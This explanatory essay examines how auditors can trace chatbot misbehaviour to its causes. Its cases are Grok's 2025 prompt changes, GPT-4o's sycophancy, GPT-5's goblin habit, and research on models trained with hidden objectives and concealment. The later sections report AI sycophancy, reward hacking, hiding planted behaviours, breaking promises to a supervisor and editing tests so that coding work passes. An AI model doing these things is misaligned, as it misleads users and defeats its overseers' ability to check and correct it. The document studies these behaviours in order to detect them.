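Vague specifications are weak evidence because they fit almost any behaviour. A promise to be "helpful and supportive" is compatible with both praise and blunt criticism. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) studied OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none of them explained how its commitments to responsible AI shaped the way it built its chatbot.

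Aaronson and Moreno also searched technical documents from three of the companies for words associated with responsibility. They found 391 in about 97,900 words, or 0.4%. Even that figure is too high, since 53 of them were forms of "open", which has many ordinary technical uses. They then asked the chatbots how they had been trained, and all four described filtering the training data to reduce bias. These answers are even weaker evidence than the documents, because a chatbot can produce a plausible account of its training without access to the records.

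Companies also have reasons to be vague. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) examined 39 fact sheets that vendors completed for US local governments, and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used such documents. Vendors often treated the sheets as marketing or a low-risk formality, and fear of lawsuits and of helping competitors limited what they disclosed. The coalition of governments that collects the sheets checks them mostly for completeness, not accuracy. Most of these vendors were much smaller than the leading chatbot companies, but the same pressures apply to any company that describes its own product in public.

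Companies edit their rules, so investigators need the version in force when the company trained the model. If a company adds a rule against flattery in May, after a scandal in April, the rule is evidence of what it wanted in May. OpenAI keeps earlier versions of its Model Spec online, so investigators can find the relevant version of its public rules, but not of its instructions to raters.

Explanations given after a scandal are weak for a similar reason. A company that faces higher penalties for wilful conduct has a motive to call its chatbot's flattery an accident, whether or not it was one. An explanation deserves more weight if it damages the company or includes details that others can check, as OpenAI's account of its GPT-4o update does in part.

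Proving that a company knew of a behaviour and kept it requires a timeline. Suppose a company releases a model on 20 March, and an internal test on 12 March found that the model endorsed users' false claims in 60% of replies, up from 35% for the previous model. If the minutes of a launch meeting on 18 March show that managers discussed the result, the company knew of the behaviour and kept it. If none of the managers looked at the result, the company was careless, but its decision-makers may not have known. If the test instead took place on 25 March, the company could not have learned of the problem from it before launch, but would still be responsible for leaving the model in place afterwards. Users would have received the same chatbot on the same day in all three cases.

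The states do not yet appear to have such a timeline for OpenAI. Zweifel-Keegan says the October suits rely on limited evidence, including chat logs and whistleblower accounts. Chat logs can show what ChatGPT did to people, and whistleblowers can say what staff knew, but neither replaces the company's own dated documents.

Investigators are trying to get those documents. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states in June 2026. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that the subpoena covers sycophancy, user engagement and retention. A memo linking sycophancy to engagement and retention would be much better evidence of a business motive than even a large number of flattering replies.

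### Do models follow their published specifications?

In *SpecEval* (2025), Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues tested whether chatbots behave as their developers promise. They divided the developers' published specifications into individual statements, generated prompts to test each one, and had the developers' own models judge whether the replies complied. They tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements and found compliance gaps of up to 20%.

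A developer can't easily dismiss a failing grade from its own model. A passing grade is weaker evidence, because the model doing the grading may have the same fault the audit is testing for. For example, a model that has learned to favour agreement may pass a flattering reply.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs*, looked for situations where the rules themselves cause problems. They generated scenarios that force a choice between two worthwhile values and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios. OpenAI's models were five to 13 times as likely to all break the Model Spec in scenarios where they disagreed strongly with one another.

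Many of these scenarios exposed contradictions or ambiguities in the specifications. If a specification requires both emotional support and frankness, and a grieving user asks whether a treatment decision was a mistake, any reply may break one rule or the other. Such a departure from the specification is poor evidence of either a training accident or a hidden aim.

Even when a chatbot clearly breaks its company's clear rule, there is room for doubt about what the company intended. Imagine 100 companies, half of which want a frank chatbot and half an agreeable one. Of the 50 that want a frank chatbot, 40 publish a rule against flattery. Of the 50 that want an agreeable one, ten publish the same rule because it looks good. Suppose training goes wrong for 30% of the companies that want a frank chatbot and works for 90% of those that want an agreeable one.

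| | Flatters by accident | Flatters by design | Share that are accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a rule against flattery | 12 | 9 | 57% |
| Published no rule | 3 | 36 | 8% |
| All companies | 15 | 45 | 25% |

An auditor who knows only that a chatbot flatters people should put the chance that the flattery is accidental at 25%. Learning that the company had published a rule against flattery raises it to 57%. The departure from the rule suggests an accident, but nine of the 21 companies in that position wanted the flattery. If companies that wanted flattery were as likely to publish the rule as those that wanted frankness, the chance would stay at 25%.

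Private records could reverse the conclusion. The auditor might also find the earlier instruction telling raters to prefer replies that make users feel good about their work. If that evidence is independent of the published rule, its ratio of 15 to 1 would cut the chance of an accident from 57% to about 8%.

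## What outsiders could have known in three cases with disclosed causes

In 2025, xAI publicly explained why Grok had misbehaved, and OpenAI explained why GPT-4o had flattered users. In 2026, OpenAI explained why its GPT-5 models had a habit of mentioning goblins. Comparing these explanations with what outsiders saw and guessed at the time shows how close their guesses were. But the companies were describing their own mistakes, usually under criticism, so their accounts also need checking.

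### Grok in 2025

Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to people on the social network X when they tag it in a post. In February 2025, when users asked it who spread the most misinformation, it replied that it had instructions to ignore sources that named Musk or Donald Trump. An xAI engineer confirmed that an employee had added the instruction (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). In May, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball, animals or taxes. xAI again blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt (The Decoder, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses*, 2025).

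A chatbot processes its system prompt when it replies, so it can sometimes quote the prompt correctly, but it can also make one up. It has no such access to its training. In May, Grok told users that its prompt required it to accept the genocide story as real. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* warns that Grok was not a reliable source, and notes that xAI did not disclose who had made the change or how.

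xAI then started publishing Grok's system prompts, which made much better outside work possible. In early July the published prompt began telling Grok to assume that opinions from the media were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could support. Users complained that Grok had moved to the right. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the nonprofit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new prompt in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*.

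The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* describes how reporters at *The New York Times* later tested this idea. They asked Grok 41 political questions through the API, using xAI's system prompts from different dates. With the 11 July prompt, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions but still leaned left on social issues such as abortion. A version of Grok with no such prompt gave much more neutral answers.

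Since the reporters varied only the prompt, the prompt must have caused the differences in Grok's answers between versions. The result is also unusually good evidence of what the company intended, because the prompts are its own dated instructions and Musk had already complained in public that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. The main uncertainty is whether the model behind the API was the same one that had been answering people on X.

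On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Experts who spoke to Czopek suspected the system prompt and Grok's training, which had included posts from X. Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". In a 12 July statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July had given Grok old instructions, which stayed active for 16 hours.

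xAI said it had found the harmful lines through ablations, which are experiments that remove one component at a time to see what changes. Willison (2025) reproduces the three lines it blamed. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. If this is right, the outsiders who suspected Grok's instructions had the right layer but the wrong lines. They blamed the prompt they could read, while xAI blamed instructions that nobody outside knew were active.

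The timing in xAI's statement fits independent evidence. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific time is 6 p.m. Eastern time, and Czopek reports that Grok began disowning its posts at around that hour.

Other parts of the statement are harder to accept. If the instruction to match the tone of a post was a main cause, Grok's worst replies should mostly have come in threads that already contained hateful posts. The historian Angus Johnston disputed that users had simply manipulated Grok into its offensive posts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. The original threads could help settle this, but some of Grok's posts now survive only as screenshots.

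xAI also called the cause "independent of the underlying language model", in a passage quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Its ablations could not have shown this. None of the three lines mentions Hitler or Jews, so something else must have supplied the content, either the posts Grok was reading or what it had learned in training. An auditor could give the same three lines and the same posts to other companies' models. If those models became rude but did not praise Hitler, Grok's training was probably a cause too. The test would need the model that was running on 8 July, and xAI replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 the next day.

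Grok 4 soon had two problems. It sometimes gave its surname as "MechaHitler", and when users asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it looked up what Musk had said. xAI explained both in a statement quoted in a later post by Willison (2025). Grok had no surname, so it searched the web and found the meme about itself. When asked for an opinion, it reasoned that an AI has none, and searched for what xAI or Musk might have said. By this account, Grok had neither learned the surname in training nor been instructed to look up Musk's views, although it looked that way from the outside.

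*New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views* reports that Willison had already guessed that Grok was inferring it should consult Musk's views, without any instruction to do so. Outsiders could make that guess because they could read Grok's prompt and summaries of its reasoning. xAI fixed both problems by changing the prompt, although no line in it had asked for either behaviour.

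### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users found that the updated model praised even nonsensical questions, and according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* it also endorsed harmful and delusional statements. eWeek suggested that the problem had started with an earlier update, on 27 March. OpenAI later blamed the April update, but eWeek's mistake was easy to make because OpenAI had not announced that update in advance. eWeek may still have been partly right, because OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

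Daily sampling would have given a better date. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends recording the exact model version, time and system instructions for every reply. The paper gives an example of why the time matters. In September 2026 the Chinese company Xiaomi replaced one of its models without changing the name that developers used to request it.

Even daily sampling could have misled an auditor about the cause. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. As with Grok 4, an instruction reduced a problem that instructions had not caused. An auditor who saw the flattery fall early on Monday and knew about the prompt change might therefore have wrongly blamed the old prompt.

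OpenAI explained the update in two posts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" while trying to improve the model's personality. It mentioned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings only as a normal part of training. The second, three days later, was more specific. It said the update had added a new reward signal based on those ratings, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

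Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination, as an invented example shows. Suppose the combined reward originally scores a frank reply one point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4. The frank reply still leads by 0.6 with any one change and by 0.2 with any two, but with all three the flattering reply leads by 0.2. Undoing any one of the changes would make the frank reply score higher again, so all three are training causes of the flattery. They reached the public on the same day in the same model, so an outsider could not have separated their effects by sending messages.

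Users who had blamed human raters for ChatGPT's flattery were close to OpenAI's explanation, but the ratings OpenAI singled out came from ordinary ChatGPT users. No test of the finished model could show which group's ratings caused the flattery, unless the two groups liked different things.

According to OpenAI's account of the launch, the company had no test for sycophancy among the evaluations it used to decide whether a model was ready. Some of its expert testers had doubts, mostly about the new model's tone and style, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial liked it. The trial's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so OpenAI was partly checking the model against the same kind of approval it had used as a reward in training. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering people would do well on those ratings.

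If the account is accurate, nobody had identified the behaviour as flattery before the release, so it was not quite "known and kept". OpenAI did know that experienced testers disliked something about the model, and decided that the ratings mattered more. This admission makes the account more believable because it damages the company.

Outside evidence also gives some support to the view that the sycophancy was an accident. Before the update, OpenAI had published rules against sycophancy in its models. It then withdrew the update within days, which a company that wanted flattery would have been less likely to do. The withdrawal is weaker evidence than the rules, because public ridicule could have forced it whether or not the company wanted flattery.

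Outsiders still have only OpenAI's word for most of the explanation. They haven't seen the weights of the reward signals, the results of the trial or the testers' comments. OpenAI itself called its explanation an "early assessment" and said that each change "may have played a part". A firmer answer would require retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, and OpenAI reported no such experiment.

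The episode supports the view that effects matter more than causes, at least in an emergency. OpenAI began restoring the old model four days before it published its fuller explanation, and the rollback worked regardless of the cause. It required an acceptable earlier version.

### Goblins in the GPT-5 models

OpenAI's GPT-5 models developed a habit of using goblins, gremlins and other creatures as metaphors. Some users noticed it at least a year before OpenAI explained it, according to Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us*. After the GPT-5.4 update, a user called pants2 complained in the Hacker News thread *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?* of seeing "goblin" three times in four messages, including in a warning about insurance-style exclusions hidden "like little goblins".

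People who replied to pants2 suggested that goblins were an efficient metaphor for messy systems, or that OpenAI had planted the word as a watermark to identify its text. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post, collects several other guesses. The blogger Scott Alexander thought that a couple of human raters had loved goblin imagery and that training had amplified that preference. Another writer attributed the habit to heavy training on code, since good programmers often talk about bugs as if they were cursed.

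The post's author also tested five GPT-5 models through the API, with requests such as naming a creature that begins with G or a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n". Each model answered each question ten times. GPT-5.5, which had attracted the most attention, never answered "goblin" to either of these. The author took this as evidence against an effect of training on human feedback and leaned towards coding personas as the explanation. After OpenAI published its findings, the author added that Alexander seemed to have been right.

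The experiment failed because most of its questions asked for a single word, while users were seeing goblins as metaphors in long explanations. Ten replies were also too few to reliably detect a rare behaviour. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its replies, ten replies will contain none about 90% of the time. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, had better evidence. It counted creature words in its own traffic across successive GPT models and confirmed that GPT-5.5 used them in that traffic without any instruction about goblins.

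Alexander's guess was also only partly right. OpenAI did trace the goblins to a reward, but one designed to encourage a particular personality. The company does not say whether human raters were involved.

### How OpenAI found the cause

OpenAI first looked into the habit in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't say whether it adjusted for reply length. Wu and colleagues warn that longer replies give any phrase more chances to appear.

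The numbers did not alarm OpenAI, and it looked no further until GPT-5.4 made the habit more obvious. It then found that creature words were especially common among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives its rate relative to the average for ChatGPT:

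- Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7
- Everything else: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Nerdy mentioned goblins about 78 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT (26.7/0.342). OpenAI reasoned that if goblins had become popular across the internet, the mentions would have been spread more evenly.

The table lists the main steps of the investigation and who could have carried them out. "Possible with a disclosure" means outsiders could do the step if OpenAI released something limited, such as a prompt or a way to get scores from a reward. "Possible only inside" means the step would require the private training data or another training run.

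| Step | Result | Who could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Count creature words in successive models | "Goblin" up 175% after GPT-5.1 | Possible from outside |
| Compare rates under each personality | Far more goblins under Nerdy | Possible from outside while OpenAI offered Nerdy |
| Calculate each personality's share of all ChatGPT traffic | 2.5% of responses, 66.7% of mentions | Possible only inside |
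| Read the Nerdy prompt | It asked for playful language | Possible with a disclosure |
| Score matched outputs with the Nerdy reward | Creature words favoured in 76.2% of datasets | Possible with a disclosure |
| Track mentions during training, with and without the prompt | Both rose by a similar proportion | Possible with a disclosure of checkpoints |
| Search the fine-tuning data | Many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" | Possible only inside |
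| Retrain without the reward or the affected data | OpenAI made both changes but gave no separate results | Possible only inside |

An outsider who had sampled every personality in time could have found that Nerdy mentioned goblins far more often than the others. But this gap would have been weak evidence about the cause, because Nerdy differed from the others in both its prompt and its training, and either could explain it. The prompt told the model to be "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise" and to make fun of pretension through playful language. A model given that prompt might mention goblins even if it had never been rewarded for doing so.

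As with flattery, more sampling would not help an outsider who lacks the reference model. If 10% of Nerdy replies contain a creature word, the outsider can't tell whether the prompt alone would have produced all of them or the reward added most of them.

Comparing versions helps a little. OpenAI's charts show that goblin mentions under Nerdy rose by 3,881% (about 40-fold) between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If the prompt's wording had stayed the same, the prompt alone could not explain that rise. But an outsider still could not tell whether GPT-5.4 had been rewarded for mentioning creatures or was just better at following instructions to be playful.

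OpenAI decided between the explanations by examining the reward itself. With help from Codex, its coding agent, it compared replies the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same task that contained neither, and checked how each reward signal had scored them. The Nerdy reward tended to score replies containing either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

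Comparing the rewards for replies with and without goblins on the same task shows whether the reward favours goblins, regardless of how often the prompt leads the model to write about them. OpenAI could measure this difference directly, while an outsider could see only the final rate of goblin replies.

The comparison leaves some doubt about what raised the reward. Replies with goblins may also have been funnier or more playful in other ways, and the reward may have favoured those qualities rather than the goblins themselves. A paired test could separate the two explanations by replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word such as "problem" and rescoring the otherwise unchanged reply. OpenAI doesn't report running such a test, or how much the scores differed in the original comparison. Either way, the habit fits the looser sense of reward hacking, because OpenAI wanted a playful personality and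 did not realise that it was giving such high rewards to creature metaphors.

### How the habit spread

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet users with other settings saw goblins too. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions through training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to the model's other replies.

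In OpenAI's charts for released models, goblin mentions rose between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 by 737% under the Quirky personality, 265% under Friendly and only 64% under the default one, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. These figures compare two finished models in everyday use, whereas the other set follows samples during training. Even so, 64% is far below 3,881%, and OpenAI's post doesn't explain the difference.

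*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined this kind of spread outside OpenAI. The researchers fine-tuned two small open models, from Meta and Alibaba, to mention goblins in every answer under one system prompt, then counted goblin mentions under other prompts. The habit spread widely when the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", but with some other training prompts it stayed largely confined to the prompt used in training. They repeated the experiment with three other behaviours and 15 training prompts in all. Habits tended to spread less when the training prompt put the model's internal state further from its default, with average correlations of 0.72 and 0.59 in the two models.

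The experiment shows that a habit learned under one personality can spread to others, but doesn't always. It can't show what happened at OpenAI, which used reinforcement learning on much larger models. Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training without a system prompt could make habits learned later spread further, which matters because companies train their models in several stages.

Mentions of goblins also spread through reused training data. If the reward favours playful replies and some of them mention goblins, the model mentions goblins more often as it trains. OpenAI then uses some of the model's replies for fine-tuning, which makes the model still more likely to mention goblins. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

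OpenAI never released GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Outsiders could observe this and conclude that the Nerdy prompt was not producing GPT-5.5's goblins. They could not tell whether the habit came from the reused examples, the reward or both. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two either, because GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause.

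The goblin case also shows the limits of looking only at a behaviour's effects. In November OpenAI measured the habit, judged it minor and left its source in place, and the habit grew in later models. OpenAI could restore an older version of GPT-4o, but to stop the goblins from returning it had to find the reward and the data that produced them. It has since removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data.

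GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins was "known and kept". OpenAI employees noticed it as soon as they began testing the model in Codex, and the company released the model with an instruction not to mention goblins or similar creatures unless they were clearly relevant. Codex stores its instructions in a file on the user's computer, where outsiders could read them. Before OpenAI published an explanation, that file was good evidence that the company knew about the habit, but it contained no clue to the cause.

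## How auditors fare on models with deliberately planted causes

Nobody outside OpenAI can check most of its explanation for GPT-4o's flattery, so a guess that agrees with the explanation may still be wrong. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to behave oddly for a reason they choose, then testing whether auditors who don't know the reason can find it. Anthropic built such a model because a known objective provides clear criteria for judging an auditor's answer.

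These tests show whether an auditor finds the behaviour and traces it to the right part of training. Because the researchers intended every behaviour they planted, the tests can't show whether an auditor could distinguish accidental behaviours from intended ones.

### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate or lower scores to replies that suggest seeing a doctor. They had a language model write blog posts, company memos and paper abstracts that described these errors as real, many of them citing a fictional Oxford study. They then continued training Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents. After this training, Haiku could describe the errors but exploited them no more than before.

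Next, the researchers trained the model to exploit 47 of the 52 errors, first with example replies and then with a reward that had the same 47 biases. They also trained it to hide what it was doing.

The five remaining errors made a conflict test possible. A model that had only learned 47 separate habits should ignore the other five, while one that had learned to do whatever reward models supposedly rate highly should exploit them too. The model exploited them, and it also adopted newly invented preferences from news articles placed in the conversation. It did this more often when the articles attributed the preferences to reward models than to others, such as mathematicians.

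When the researchers left out the documents but kept the rest of the training, these behaviours became much rarer, so the documents were a training cause.

Four teams then investigated the model. They had to explain one of the five untrained behaviours, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and list other behaviours with the same cause. To pass, a team had to name the reward-model errors as the cause and identify more than 90% of them.

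| Team | Access | Researcher-hours | Found the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoders | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | API only | Over 70 | No |

The hours for the first three teams are the time they took to find the invented documents, which made up one in 10,000 items in the pretraining data they received. One researcher on the first team gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and used a sparse autoencoder to see which internal features became active. One of these features was also active on the documents about reward-model errors.

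Marks and colleagues later used the same sentence in an ordinary search for text with a similar meaning, and one of the documents ranked 20th. That search doesn't use the audited model, so much of the first team's success may have come from having the data. The autoencoder did better than the search when both started from an example of the behaviour. Searching the data with a chocolate-filled recipe turns up other recipes, but the autoencoder features active while the model writes such a recipe include some about reward-model errors.

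The third team had the model's weights but only sent it messages. Hundreds of times, the team began the model's reply with words suggesting private notes about what not to mention, then let the model continue. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the training data for those words when it found the documents by chance, because a fictional name appeared in two places.

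The fourth team, all researchers from outside Anthropic, never found the cause and identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It could not rule out that the model behaved oddly "because it was directly trained to". The training data would have ruled this out for the model's odd habit in poems, because it contained no examples of that habit.

Since the third and fourth teams both studied the model from outside, the comparison suggests that training data mattered more than weights. But there were only four teams, which differed in size and background, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from their relative performance. The game was also unusually easy for anyone with the data, because the documents explicitly described the cause, which real training data may never do.

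The fourth team failed, but it could have tested the right explanation using only the API. If asked directly about the Oxford study, the model would describe it and list all 52 errors. An auditor who suspected the true cause could also have run the news-article test, which only involves sending messages. The team never reached the right explanation because it had too many possible ones to search through.

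### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user, deferring to users who are wrong, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in four ways, teaching it through either example conversations or documents describing the model, then using one of two methods to train the model not to admit it.

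The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool set.

With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all used a second language model to write many varied prompts:

- Text completion, in which the audited model continues a passage of plain text outside the chat format, raised success to 58.0%.
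- Making the model write the user's next message raised it to 53.2%.
- Writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue raised it to 51.6%.

Tools that read or altered the model's internal activity did worse. With one that was meant to make the model more honest, success fell to 22.3%, partly because the altered models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those instead of the real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often neglected useful tools. In two-thirds of the runs where agents could use text completion but had to write their own prompts for it, they never used it.

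The three best tools are all black-box, but they go beyond what a chatbot app normally allows. A ChatGPT user can't write the first half of ChatGPT's reply or make ChatGPT write the user's next message.

How the researchers trained a model affected the agent's success about as much as which tools the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents and had weaker concealment training. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, which were trained on example conversations and had stronger concealment training. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which group commercial chatbots most resemble.

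Some planted behaviours may also be easier to find because the model mentions them in its written reasoning. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), black-box auditors did better on models that mentioned their bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79. Outsiders who can't read a chatbot's full reasoning may therefore do worse than auditors in such studies.

### Naming a behaviour and naming its cause

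Black-box tools did best in AuditBench, but the team with only API access failed in the auditing game. The main reason for the difference is that auditors in AuditBench have to identify what a model does, while teams in the game had to work out why. "It flatters people" is a correct answer for all four of AuditBench's flattering models, although two learned flattery from example conversations and two from documents. AuditBench also allows ten guesses, whereas the game required teams to identify the right explanation and nearly all of 52 behaviours.

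The AuditBench results contain a faint clue to the cause. With the best tool, text completion, the agent succeeded in about 85% of runs on models trained on documents. Its overall rate of 58% implies that it succeeded in about 31% of runs on models trained on conversations. Among these models, when the agent finds the behaviour with that tool, the model is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to have learned it from documents as from conversations. But researchers could calculate this only because they knew how each model had been trained, and a commercial chatbot learns from both kinds of material.

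Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, tried one tool on both tasks. An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They trained it on hundreds of versions of Llama, each paired with a description of the behaviour they had planted. On AuditBench, an agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool they compared. The AuditBench paper reports 58% for its best tool.

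They also tried the adapter on a copy of the auditing-game model that three of them had helped to build from Llama. With the adapter, the model revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, up from two without it, but never revealed that it was pursuing high scores from reward models. This is not very surprising, since the adapter had learned from descriptions of behaviours, not of their causes.

The adapter can also be wrong about behaviours. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that it missed some planted behaviours entirely and consistently reported others that weren't there. Their own adapter detected all seven behaviours they tested, but it requires the model's fine-tuning dataset, and an auditor who had that could look for the cause in it directly.

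### False alarms

Every AuditBench model has a planted behaviour to find, and the agent's wrong guesses carry no penalty. An auditor of a real chatbot doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and a false accusation could be harmful.

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured false alarms by including models with no planted flaws. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke and made three flawed copies of each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an abrupt jump in risk at an arbitrary point. GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only submit patients' details and read the predictions.

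The auditor found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits (96%), but it also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 60% of those reports failed the check. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of the 1,089 described something the researchers couldn't find in the model.

GPT-6 Astra reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of clean models and in at least 69 of the 72 audits of flawed ones. Such a report therefore raises the odds of a planted flaw by a factor of only about 1.1.

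The first problem on its list was more informative. It was the planted flaw in 68 of 72 audits of flawed models, and it passed the check in only six of 24 audits of clean models. If the first problem passes the check, the odds of a planted flaw rise almost fourfold.

The 96% is probably higher than an auditor would manage without help, since the prompt named the three kinds of flaw to look for. A simple program written to find those three kinds found all 24.

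Anyone who sends a chatbot thousands of messages will find some odd phrase or inconsistency. Before looking for its cause, an auditor should confirm it with new messages and run the same search on other chatbots, to see how often the search finds something similar.

The clinical study also shows how a correct finding about behaviour can suggest the wrong cause. Liu and Yang added the flaws to the models' outputs after training, so an auditor who correctly found that a model had the effect of age wrong would still have been mistaken to say that the model had learned the error from its data.

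### A test for reward-seeking

The auditing-game model was trained on text about what reward models score highly, and it behaved accordingly. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, worked with OpenAI to look for a similar tendency in a model where nobody had planted it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs, and a belief here is information that the model has absorbed and acts on.

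Reward-seeking is normally hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves identically to one that follows the developer, as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers therefore built a conflict test by teaching two copies of a model opposite beliefs.

They did this by fine-tuning each copy on thousands of invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of Python code and the developer preferred another. The second copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured the gap in their behaviour:

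gap = R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

Here R is the share of answers that use style f, and ¬f is the alternative style. G is the grader and D is the developer (or another party, such as users). Their subscripts show which style each prefers. A positive gap means the model follows the grader's preference over D's.

The documents have to describe two parties with conflicting preferences. If they described only the grader's preference, a model might infer that users wanted the same style and adopt it to please them. In early trials with documents about a single party, behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described.

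The researchers applied the test to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap changed much less when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

Another version of the test concerned honesty. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its task.

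| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before the researchers taught it anything, so the documents did not create the dishonesty. They changed how often the model kept its promise once it had learned that honesty was rewarded.

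To validate the test, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party for all three on short Python tasks. On the other three sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

A stronger check used two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had independently trained to reward-hack by editing the tests in coding tasks. The average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it rose only from 2 points to 15. Redwood had also judged that Kimi learned the behaviour less strongly, which is some evidence that the gap measures something real.

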